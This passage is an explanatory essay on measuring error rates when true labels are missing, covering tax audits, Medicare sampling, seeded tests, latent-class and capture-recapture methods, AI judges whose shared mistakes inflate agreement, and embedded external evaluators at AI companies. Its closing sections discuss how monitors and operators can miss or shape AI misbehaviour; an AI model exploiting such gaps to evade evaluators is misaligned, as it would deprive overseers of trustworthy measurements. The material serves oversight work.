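"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" used 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,627 operational audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the paper estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. This comparison needs no ground truth about anyone's taxes, because it only counts whom the IRS audited.

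Ground truth was necessary for the next step, which was to find out whether Black taxpayers underreport more. Elzayn and colleagues concentrated on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, because most of the disparity arose among them. For each racial group and each level of underreporting, they calculated

audit rate at that level = (share of audited people at that level × group's audit rate) / share of all people at that level.

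The denominator of the fraction is the share of the whole group that underreported by a large amount, which is known only from random audits. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of a group, and 30% of those audited underreported by a large amount. If random audits show that 15% of the whole group did so, the audit rate among large underreporters is 0.30 × 2% / 0.15 = 4%.

At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others, so differences in the amount underreported can't explain the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues used the 71,878 random audits from the five years to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. If the IRS had tried to recover as much underreported tax of any kind as possible, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. When the simulation targeted only overclaimed credits, the publicly stated aim of the main audit program for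 these claimants, Black claimants were selected more often. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that much of the disparity comes from the choice of what to look for.

Neither kind of audit gives perfect labels. The random audits miss some underreporting, although the known problems are mostly among people with very high incomes. The IRS conducts 94% of its operational audits of these claimants by letter, and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Some of the underreporting it found may therefore reflect unanswered letters rather than incorrect claims, which could distort the comparison if one group is less likely to reply.

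### Medicare's yearly sample

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Each year it takes a stratified random sample of the claims that doctors, hospitals and suppliers submit, and reviewers compare each sampled claim with the patient's medical records. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts the rate of improper payments in traditional Medicare at 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, for the 2025 fiscal year, based on claims from July 2023 to June 2024.

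HHS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) describes a method that gives each sampled claim a weight of N/n, where N is the number of claims in its stratum and n is the number sampled from it. Since a claim's chance of selection is n/N, this is the Horvitz–Thompson rule. Reviewers see both claims that Medicare paid and claims that it refused to pay.

The weights matter because the strata differ so much. Medical equipment and supplies account for about 2% of the money but 23% of the claims in the calculation. Their improper payment rate is 24.12%, compared with 3.15% for inpatient hospital care. An unweighted average would give medical equipment and supplies far too much influence over the national figure.

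The 6.55% measures improper payments, not fraud. Providers normally have 45 days to send their records, and a payment counts as improper if the records are missing or incomplete. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that for most improper payments across its programmes, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the payment was proper. Unlike ShotSpotter's accuracy rate, which treats unresolved alerts as correct, Medicare's rate treats unresolved payments as errors, so it probably overstates how much money went to people who should not have had it.

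The review is also biased in the other direction, because a dishonest provider who invents a complete set of records may pass it. HHS acknowledges that the payments counted as correct could include fraud its reviewers didn't notice.

A random sample can lose cases before the error rate is calculated. Of 49,061 claims sampled, 37,651 were used in the calculation. Most of the 11,410 excluded claims came from hospitals and other institutions, where 38% of the sampled claims were dropped for reasons such as being returned to the provider or never being resolved. Many of these were probably unfinished claims that don't belong in a payment error rate. But if an auditor dropped difficult cases for other reasons, the sample would become selective, so it is useful that HHS publishes how many claims were dropped.

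### Planting cases with known answers

When errors are too rare to find by sampling, a tester can create *seeded cases*, which are items with known answers, and add them to the normal flow of work without telling the people or systems under test.

Airport baggage screening is the standard example of testing with known answers. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener, who doesn't know whether the threat is real, either stops the bag or clears it. The software then reveals that the threat was fictional and records a hit or a miss. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could wait decades to learn how well its screeners detect them, but the added images can supply hundreds of tests a month.

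The label is independent because the tester fixed Y before anyone looked at the bag. Hits divided by seeded threats gives the sensitivity, but the number of real threats that get through also depends on how many people try to carry one.

Seeded cases can also measure the discovery rate. Suppose an operator's staff report that 1.5% of outputs are wrong. A tester plants 100 known errors among the outputs, and the staff report 40 of them. If real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, the true error rate is 1.5% / 0.40 = 3.75%. A city could similarly test gunshot detection by setting off fireworks at recorded times, then counting how many produce an alert and how many of those alerts the police report as false. Dividing the second count by the first would give the discovery rate, which is missing from ShotSpotter's accuracy claims.

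That calculation rests on a large assumption, because testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Screeners may catch 95% of the guns in the image library and still miss an explosive whose shape isn't in it. The difficulty of the planted errors also matters. According to Bakalar and colleagues, error rates on a social network depend heavily on easy decisions, such as whether "Happy birthday!" is harassment. They also describe how bullies could lower the measured miss rate by flooding the platform with obvious abuse, because the filter would catch nearly all of it. A tester who plants obvious errors would accidentally make the miss rate misleadingly low in the same way.

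Seeding overstates sensitivity when people recognise the planted items. Suppose screeners normally catch 60% of threats, but half of the planted ones have blurred edges that give them away, and screeners catch all of those. The measured sensitivity is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. Frequent tests may also keep screeners more alert, which is good for safety but means the result doesn't apply to an airport without the tests.

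Companies also use seeded cases to test the people who label AI outputs. According to Luo and Gao, Meta puts conversations with already audited labels into its raters' queue without telling the raters. It tested reviewers on audited conversations every two weeks and reassigned reviewers more than 70 times as a result.

### Hiding the output from the reviewer

In *blinded review*, the person who labels a case doesn't see the system's output. A reviewer who sees the output may defer to it, and the label then depends on the output even if the case was chosen at random. If reviewers accept half of the wrong outputs they are shown, a true error rate of 10% appears as 5%.

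An experiment with radiologists suggests that the effect can be large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on a standard scale and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. After a practice round with only correct suggestions, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
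|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggested grade was wrong. The scale makes finer distinctions than cancer or no cancer, so a wrong grade does not always mean a missed tumour. Still, a hospital would greatly overestimate an AI system's accuracy if it tested the system by asking radiologists to confirm its grades.

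Blinding reviewers to the software's flags is pointless if every claimant in their sample was flagged. Including claimants the software didn't flag fixes this, which is another reason to sample them. When the output itself is being graded, as with a chatbot's reply, reviewers have to read it, but the people running the audit can still hide the system's confidence and any score an AI judge has already given.

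In Meta's process for evaluating business chatbots, an AI judge labels each sampled conversation, and a human reviewer labels it without seeing the judge's verdict. If they agree, their label stands. Otherwise, a second reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. More senior reviewers audit a sample of these decisions.

Luo and Gao say the blind first step reduces the influence of the judge's answer on reviewers, but they didn't compare it with a version in which reviewers see the verdict. For one chatbot, the combined process judged task completion correctly 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the judge alone and 68% for people alone. This fits the idea that two separate opinions are better than one, though the comparison has no margins of error. If the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, it counts as agreement and never reaches the second reviewer.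 Catching these mistakes would also require a random audit of the cases where the two agree.

Meta's experience supports such audits. One set of AI judges had been in use for over a year, and the usual measures of its separate parts looked acceptable. The first independent audit found that it was no better than chance at detecting when a chatbot had failed at something it could have done. The share of real failures it caught was two percentage points lower than the share of good conversations it wrongly flagged. By the last reported audit, after repeated corrections, the share of failures caught was 55 points higher than the share of good conversations wrongly flagged.

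Later, the audit stopped working as a check on the human reviewers. Their labels no longer disagreed with the auditors' on any measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. That seems right, because people who judge difficult conversations separately should sometimes disagree.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some random checks would be unacceptable. A bank can lend to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants and accept the losses, but a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to see who commits another crime. Nobody learns what the defendants in jail would have done if released, so software that predicts which defendants will miss their trial or reoffend has selective labels.

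Comparing jailed defendants with released ones who look the same on paper doesn't reliably show what the jailed defendants would have done if released, because a judge may have jailed someone over a courtroom threat that the file doesn't mention. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes using the differences between judges instead. Some judges release many more defendants than others, and in many courts which judge gets a case is largely a matter of chance.

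Suppose lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900, and 180 of those released miss their trial. The strict judges release 700, and 120 of those released miss theirs.

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judges released. The records contain an outcome for every one of them.
2. Let the software rank these 900 by risk and "jail" the 200 riskiest on paper. This leaves 700, the same number that the strict judges released.
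3. Count how many of the remaining 700 missed their trial. If 90 of the 200 riskiest did, the answer is 180 − 90 = 90.

At the same release rate, the software's choices lead to 90 missed trials and the strict judges' lead to 120, and this comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The method assumes that both groups of judges see similar defendants. If the lenient judges worked in a court for minor offences, their 900 would have been safer to begin with, and the software would get credit for that. Researchers can compare the defendants' ages, charges and criminal records, but not the things that only the judge saw. They have to rely on the assignment of cases to make the groups similar in those respects, so an overseer should find out how the court actually assigns cases.

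Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less reliable than a comparison between judges that uses only recorded outcomes, because they come from a broader simulation that also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

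Even that comparison leaves out some defendants. In the example, the lenient judges jailed 100 people, so the software never had to decide about them. Its good result depends partly on the judges having already jailed the people who may have been the most dangerous. If the software decided alone, it might release some of those 100, and no judge's records contain evidence of what would happen next.

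## Estimating errors from several imperfect sources

An audit works only if someone can establish the truth about the cases in the sample. Sometimes nobody can, and the overseer must rely on several imperfect sources, such as three doctors' opinions or two lists of the dead. The overseer can estimate how accurate each source is from how often the sources agree, but only if their mistakes are unrelated.

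Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method of this kind for medical records. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and uses that guess to estimate how often each observer errs. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Statisticians call the approach *latent-class analysis* because the true class of each case is latent, or unobserved.

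The method relies on how often people agree on yes-or-no questions. Two people who answer by tossing coins agree half the time. If two people agree much more often than that and their mistakes are unrelated, it is probably because both are usually right.

### The three-rater formula

Suppose raters A, B and C each label the same claimants +1 (undeclared income) or −1 (none). Suppose also that the two classes are equally common and that each rater is as accurate on one as on the other. Multiplying two raters' labels gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the average product is the share of claimants they agree on minus the share they disagree on.

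| Pair | Cases where they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, derive each rater's accuracy from these three numbers:

1. Code the truth, Y, as +1 or −1 too. A's label times Y is +1 when A is right and −1 when A is wrong. Call its average a, and define b and c in the same way.
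2. A's label times B's label equals (A's label × Y) × (B's label × Y), because Y × Y is always 1.
3. If the raters' mistakes are unrelated, the average of that product is a × b. The other two pairs give a × c and b × c.
4. Therefore (AB × AC) / BC = (ab × ac) / bc = a².

Here a² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a = 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. Without checking any claimant's bank records, the same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

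The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make A wrong 90% of the time. If all three raters reversed every answer, they would agree exactly as often. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the raters do better than chance on average.

### Raters that share mistakes

Now let A, B and C be three copies of one AI model. They always agree, so all three products equal 1 and the formula gives 1 × 1 / 1 = 1. By this calculation the model is perfect, even if it is wrong about every claimant.

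This can happen even when the raters aren't identical. Suppose three models have all learned that irregular wages mean undeclared income, a rule that is wrong for 30% of claimants in each class. Each model departs from the rule at random in 5% of cases, so each is right 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68% of the time. Any two of them agree in 90.5% of cases, which gives an average product of 0.81. From this, the formula estimates each model's accuracy at 95%, which is actually how often each model follows the rule.

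The formula can also underrate the most useful rater. Suppose A, B and C are each right 80% of the time, but A and B share some of their mistakes and agree in 82% of cases. C's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so C agrees with each of them in 68% of cases. The formula then estimates A and B's accuracy at 90% each and C's at only 72.5%.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) examines the three-test case and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the independence assumption fails. It recommends using biological knowledge of how the tests produce their results to justify the assumption.

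### Estimates checked against the truth

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Each population's two-by-two table of results provides three independent numbers, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. The method assumes that the tests' mistakes are unrelated and that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

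Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium. From the test results alone, they estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The figures agree well, but this comparison checks only the rates of missed cases, and the 362 patients came from the same study that supplied the sanatorium data.

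Other comparisons have gone much worse. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives two examples where researchers also had the true answers. One involved three hearing tests on 666 people. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three questions about their grades, and researchers could check their answers against the registrar's records.

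| Source | Misses estimated from agreement | Misses measured against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Hearing test 2 | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Hearing test 3 | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| "Did you ever receive a grade of 'D' or 'F'?" | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Any unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| Worst grade ever received? | 1.2% | 25.0% |

A quarter of the graduates with a D or an F did not report it when asked directly. Those who hid or had forgotten a bad grade probably gave the same false answer to more than one question, and the method counted their consistency as accuracy. Spencer explains that, under common conditions, fitting a latent-class model in effect selects the hidden classes that make the raters' errors as small as possible, so the model tends to underestimate those errors.

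Statisticians have applied the Hui–Walter method to criminal trials too, using 411 burglary and car theft cases in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. They estimated that judges convicted none of the innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. Even a precise estimate would be doubtful, because judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool both.

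### AI models without an answer key

Several recent papers estimate the accuracy of AI models in this way. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the correlations between models' answers over many questions and doesn't require the correct answers. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested two estimators from *Beyond Majority Voting* on nine small language models, withholding the known correct answers from the estimators. Both estimators ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 10 points for one estimator and 14 for the other.

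Rozza and colleagues also adapted the Dawid–Skene method to weight each model's answers. The weighted answers were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a simple majority vote. Weights based on labelled questions did no better, at 76.2%. But the method's average confidence in its answers was 99.1%, so although agreement between models was useful for deciding which ones to trust, it was a poor way to estimate how often the combined answer was wrong.

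They also found that the method can settle on a badly wrong solution. When each model gave only one answer per question, one solution treated the strongest models as the least reliable, and only about 9% of its answers were correct, but it fitted the unlabelled data better than the sensible solution did. The researchers avoided it because their calculation started from a reasonable guess.

Agreement sometimes tracks accuracy very closely. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well four models could tell which way each symbol on an eye chart pointed. Across eight combinations of model and setting, agreement with the consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy, because the consensus was usually right and agreeing with it was nearly the same as being right. The paper warns that agreement on one chart, where every symbol pointed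 right, was not evidence that the models had read the symbols, because they already tended to answer "right".

*NepPlural* (2026) shows that agreement between models can be misleading. The models in the study sorted online comments about migration from Nepal by the kind of person speaking. When they had to pick a category for every comment, they agreed with one another but assigned categories to comments that human readers thought fitted none. A check based on agreement between models would have accepted these labels, and only the human labels revealed the mistake.

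AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim calculate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that ten judges supplied about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

### Deaths missing from every list

Researchers can also use the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many events are missing from all of them, including deaths that appear in neither an official total nor a count like Airwars'. The method is called *capture–recapture*, after biologists' practice of marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next.

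Suppose one group lists 100 deaths and another lists 80, and 40 names are on both lists. The second group found 40 of the first group's 100 names, so it seems to find 40% of deaths. If its 80 names are 40% of the total, the total is

100 × 80 / 40 = 200.

The lists contain 140 different names between them, so about 60 deaths are on neither.

The same calculation could estimate a system's undiscovered mistakes. If appeals exposed 100 wrongful fraud findings and a legal charity separately found 80, with 40 in common, the estimated total would be about 200, and appeals would have exposed about half of them.

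The result depends on the lists being independent. If both groups take names from the same newspaper, their lists will overlap more and look more complete than they are. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) points out that the opposite happens if the groups work in different regions or draw on rival political parties. In each row below, the true number of deaths is 200 and the lists have 100 and 80 names.

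| How the groups collect names | Names in common | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40 | 200 |
| Partly from the same newspaper | 64 | 125 |
| From rival political parties | 20 | 400 |

Matching errors also distort the estimate. If different spellings hide 10 of the 40 shared names, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. If some families are too frightened to report a death to anyone, those deaths appear on no list and can't be detected from the overlap.

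According to HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, three or more lists let analysts model the dependence between lists and the differences in people's chances of being recorded, though this is not always practical. Three lists sort the known dead into seven groups, such as those on the first list only or those on all three. Nobody observes the eighth group, the dead on no list, so analysts must still assume something about how it relates to the other seven.

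### The death toll in Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used capture–recapture to estimate deaths in the 1980–2000 war between the state and Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. HRDAG researchers and commission analysts combined the commission's data with five other databases. HRDAG's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* recounts their 2003 estimates that the war had killed about 69,000 people and that Shining Path was responsible for more deaths than any other party.

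The other databases contained few Shining Path killings, so in most places there was too little overlap to estimate those killings directly. The analysts instead estimated all killings and the state's killings, then subtracted the second estimate from the first.

The economist Silvio Rendón argued in 2019 that combining the perpetrators had distorted the result. To see how that can happen, suppose the state and the guerrillas each kill 200 people. List 1 records half of the state's victims and a tenth of the guerrillas', and list 2 does the reverse. For either perpetrator alone, the lists have 100 and 20 names with 10 in common, which correctly gives 200 deaths. When the perpetrators are combined, each list has 120 names with 20 in common, which gives 720 deaths instead of 400.

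Rendón proposed estimating Shining Path's killings directly in the 9 of 59 groups of cases with enough data, and extending the results to the other 50. This gave a total of about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for a much larger share. In reply, Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), in *Reality and risk*, made three objections:

- Rendón's estimate of Shining Path's killings was lower than the number that interviewers had documented since 2003.
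- The nine groups were unrepresentative, because they were the ones with enough records.
- In a statistical comparison, Rendón's method performed worse than the commission's.

Rendón answered that the newer data were closer to the direct estimate of 18,341 Shining Path killings than to the commission's 31,331. This supports the lower figure less than it seems to, because a count of documented deaths can prove an estimate too low but not too high. The objection about unrepresentative groups is also strong, since places with many records probably differ from places with few. But neither point shows that 31,331 is right. Manrique-Vallier and Ball say they are not defending the original results, and they acknowledge that many records didn't identify the killer and that both sides' statistical models have important limitations.

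A later analysis, *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019), added a seventh list, a large government dataset published in 2006, and used a more flexible model that can handle missing information about the killer or the place.

### What can be tested

With only three raters, the three agreement rates determine the three accuracies exactly, leaving no data to check the assumptions. A fourth rater can provide a check. In the earlier example, the raters were each right 80% of the time, and A and B shared mistakes. If we add D, whose mistakes are unrelated to anyone's, the formula estimates A's accuracy as 90% when it uses B and C, but 80% when it uses C and D. The disagreement between the two estimates shows that some of the raters' mistakes are related.

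*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* applies a formal version of this check to tests for a gene variant. The researchers added correlations between the tests to their model and found no convincing evidence that the tests' errors were related.

A fourth rater does not help if it shares the others' fault. If another model learned the irregular-wages rule, every combination of three would still give 95%, even with a hundred such models. Tests of a statistical model's fit can also miss related errors, a problem van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues examined in detail in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that researchers should ideally specify in advance which diagnostic tests are likely to err together,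 based on what they know about how the tests work.

Adding populations can test a different assumption, that each test has the same error rates in every population. With two populations, the Hui–Walter method has only as many numbers as unknowns, but a third brings the total to nine numbers for seven unknowns. If no single set of error rates fits all three populations, the tests may work differently in each, for example because the disease is more advanced in a sanatorium than in a school. This check would still miss a mistake that the tests share equally in every population.

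The best check uses a subgroup with known answers, like the patients with a positive culture. If an outside checker investigated 100 randomly chosen claimants, the three models that follow the irregular-wages rule would be right on roughly 68 instead of 95.

Disagreement between judges can prove that some of their answers are wrong, even without labels. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this reasoning by finding every set of scores that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including sets in which their errors are related. Such a method can prove that judges are making mistakes, but judges who agree may still be wrong.

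Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) state the limit in general terms in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Suppose several AI models label comments as toxic or not, and nothing restricts how their errors are related. Any share of toxic comments from 0% to 100% then fits the answers equally well, because the models might all be reacting to something unrelated to toxicity, such as the length of the comment. Adding models, adding comments or repeating questions doesn't narrow the range, and neither does assuming that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones.

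Accuracy figures from an outside check do narrow it. If a model catches at least a share a of toxic comments and clears at least a share b of the others, and it flags a share w in total, then

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true share of toxic comments ≤ w / a.

If a model flags 30% of comments, catches at least 80% of toxic ones and clears at least 90% of the rest, then between 22% and 37.5% of the comments are toxic. This range applies only if the model is at least that accurate on these comments, which is a reason to check it on a random sample of them.

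*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that measuring how often a system is wrong requires a minimum number of labelled cases, however many unlabelled ones the evaluator has. This minimum grows with the variety of patterns that the right answers could follow.

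## Who controls the error labels

An operator can shape its measured error rate even after it hires an honest checker. Suppose the benefits agency lets the outside checker investigate flagged claimants at random but writes the list of claimants. The agency leaves off 250 wrongly flagged people whose payments it restored after they complained. The other 750 include only 150 mistakes, so a random sample from the list gives an error rate of about 20%, while the true rate among all 1,000 flagged claimants is 40%.

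The agency could get a similar result in several other ways, and each has its own safeguard:

| What the operator controls | How the agency could use it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an error | Count any gap between wage records and a claim as undeclared income, even a harmless one | Someone else writes the definition before the system runs, and old cases keep their old definition |
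| List of cases | Leave out people who complained | A numbered log of every output, which the checker compares with an outside count, such as payments stopped |
| Access to evidence | Show the checker its own file but not the bank records | A legal right to see records and contact the people affected |
| Preservation of records | Delete the wage data before anyone asks for it | A minimum storage period, and a ban on deleting disputed cases |
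| Publication | Release the good audits and hold back the bad ones | A public register of audits, with fixed publication dates and a note wherever the operator removed something |

An operator that gives up one of these powers can often use another. If the agency has to publish every audit, it can still withhold the bank records and leave most cases unresolved. Budget cuts can also weaken oversight, as when the Pentagon kept its policy on civilian harm but cut most of the office that supports it.

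### Reporting under legal definitions

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that partly or fully drive themselves. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For fully automated systems, companies also file monthly reports of lesser crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage.

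The company doesn't decide whether its software was at fault. Because of the 30-second window, the company also can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver right before impact.

But the company still supplies the list of cases, because it only has to report the crashes it knows about. Cars that automatically upload data reveal more crashes than cars whose owners have to phone in a report, so a company with good monitoring can look more dangerous than one with poor monitoring. The order also doesn't require companies to report miles driven, which are needed to turn crash counts into rates. And companies can ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential.

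A company may also file a misleading report. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In this case, a precise definition was not enough without someone who could demand the video and punish the omission.

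The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. The provider must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner if someone died or the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

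The Act leaves more to the company's judgement than the crash order does. An incident is serious only if the system led, directly or indirectly, to a harm such as death, serious injury or a breach of fundamental rights, and the provider is the first to assess whether there is a link. A wrong output that causes no such harm doesn't count. These reports could warn regulators about dangerous systems, but nobody could calculate an error rate from them.

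The Act is stronger on preserving evidence. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Providers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though that may be too short. For example, Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing its fraud findings in 2017, more than a year after it stopped making them automatically.

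The Act will do little about missing labels in predictive policing, because police forces don't have to give providers sensitive operational data for this monitoring. It will do nothing about missing labels in targeted killing, because it doesn't cover military systems.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, into its offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

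These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

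OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the general terms, which allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and request publication delays. The details come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from the announcements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

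| Evaluator at OpenAI | Whose labels it uses | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI's records and its own tests | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately |
| METR | OpenAI's monitoring records and its own searches for failures | Its first assessment covers one large training run |
| Transluce | Mainly OpenAI's own evaluations, with some tests of its own | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
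| Goodfire | Its own analysis of the models' inner workings | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

An evaluator who only reviews a company's labels can find a miscount but will probably overlook a failure that nobody recorded. METR's assignment at OpenAI is particularly useful because it includes looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the training run, but it can't say how often such misbehaviour occurs in runs it hasn't examined.

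The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught problems like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce will see at least one internal model, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings, but the public won't learn what Transluce finds about that model.

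NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

The evaluators can still disclose many of these limits. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work is essential. Readers who know that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement can take that into account, even if they can't see the statement.

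### Where METR and Anthropic differed

The OpenAI pilots have just begun, but METR has already published findings about Anthropic. These findings come from an assessment that started in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that indicator but omitted how close the figure was to two.

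METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

By October, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and the threshold applies only if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may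 imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

Part of this disagreement is about the baseline. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a doubling since then may be less than a doubling of its fastest earlier rate. Anthropic defined the threshold and also judges when the company has crossed it, so an outside estimate of the speed-up does not settle the question.

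METR's figure isn't an independent label either. According to Brinsa, METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic staff and did not try the unreleased models itself. METR interpreted the evidence independently, but most of that evidence came from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's interpretation well.

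In an earlier review, of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found a small example of a default label. The report cited a staff survey on whether AI could automate research, and the survey summary had counted one missing response as a "no". One response would hardly matter in a large survey, but METR also criticised this survey's sample size. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

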